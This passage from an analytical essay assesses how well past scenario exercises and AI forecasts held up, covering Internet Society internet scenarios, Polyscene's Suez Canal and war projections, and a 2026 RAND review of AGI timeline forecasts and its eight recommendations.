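Porous Garden describes well what smartphones did to the internet, though this was easier to foresee because Apple had opened its App Store the year before. The other three scenarios also came partly true. Anyone can still put up a website, China and Russia block many foreign services, and a few companies dominate search and social media. The four scenarios were alternatives, but the real internet combined parts of each, with a shared base and more closed services on top. AI may also turn out differently at different layers, and a planner who picked one scenario for the whole stack would miss that.

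The Internet Society gave no probabilities for its scenarios, so readers cannot score them as a forecast. Four scenarios that cover most possibilities will nearly always include something that resembles the outcome.

Polyscene's results are easier to check. Besides the wars described earlier, Abdelwahed and colleagues modelled shipping through the Suez Canal from January 2021. The software produced three outcomes: the route closes, shipping lines divert, or both. These covered the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024. The first two events were easy to cover because the three outcomes include nearly everything that can go wrong with a canal.

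Its war scenarios are more impressive in this respect. They put five of 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three that did go to war. Five pairs picked at random would include all three only about 2% of the time. But the rules came after the wars, so only scenarios published before the events can show whether the method works.

### RAND's 2026 review

The review by Sarma and colleagues concerns when AGI might arrive, but most of its criticisms also apply to forecasts of convergence. It finds that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates. It treats the direction of this shift as much more reliable than any particular date, partly because the answers depend so heavily on the question asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the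 full automation of labour. "Fragmentation" is at least as vague as "AGI", so forecasters who disagree about it may often be answering different questions.

The review makes eight recommendations. The first three are about using forecasts, and the rest are about improving them.

1. Use forecasts to structure scenarios, instead of optimising for a single date.
2. Build the capacity to adapt, and decide in advance what will prompt a reassessment.
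3. Link forecasts to decisions by making them conditional on policies.
4. Bring in more methods and disciplines, including economics and history.
5. Have independent researchers stress-test influential models.
6. Fund continuous, independent testing of what AI can do.
7. Monitor progress often enough to notice sudden changes.
8. Have AI companies track how far AI is automating their own research.

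Language models drafted most of the review's text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. They say it is not a systematic review, so it may have overlooked relevant work. Its recommendations are sensible, but several are not new. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) asked a small group of experts what the field should work on. The experts' highest priorities included checking forecasts against results and making forecasts useful for decisions. The RAND review still recommends both six years later, which suggests that a lack of funding is a bigger obstacle than a lack of ideas.

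The third and fifth recommendations seem the most valuable for the convergence question. Of those listed, only conditional forecasts directly address whether a choice would change the outcome, and independent checks would show how much a scenario's ending depends on its writers' assumptions.

Even a well-tested forecast can affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as Gordon Moore's observation about progress in chips and became a target the industry planned around. Something similar could happen with a split between the United States and China. In the stag hunt described earlier, each government wants to do whatever the other does, so if both believe a forecast, whether of a split or of openness, both will act in line with it. The forecast would then seem correct, but that would not show that the outcome was likely before anyone published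 the forecast.
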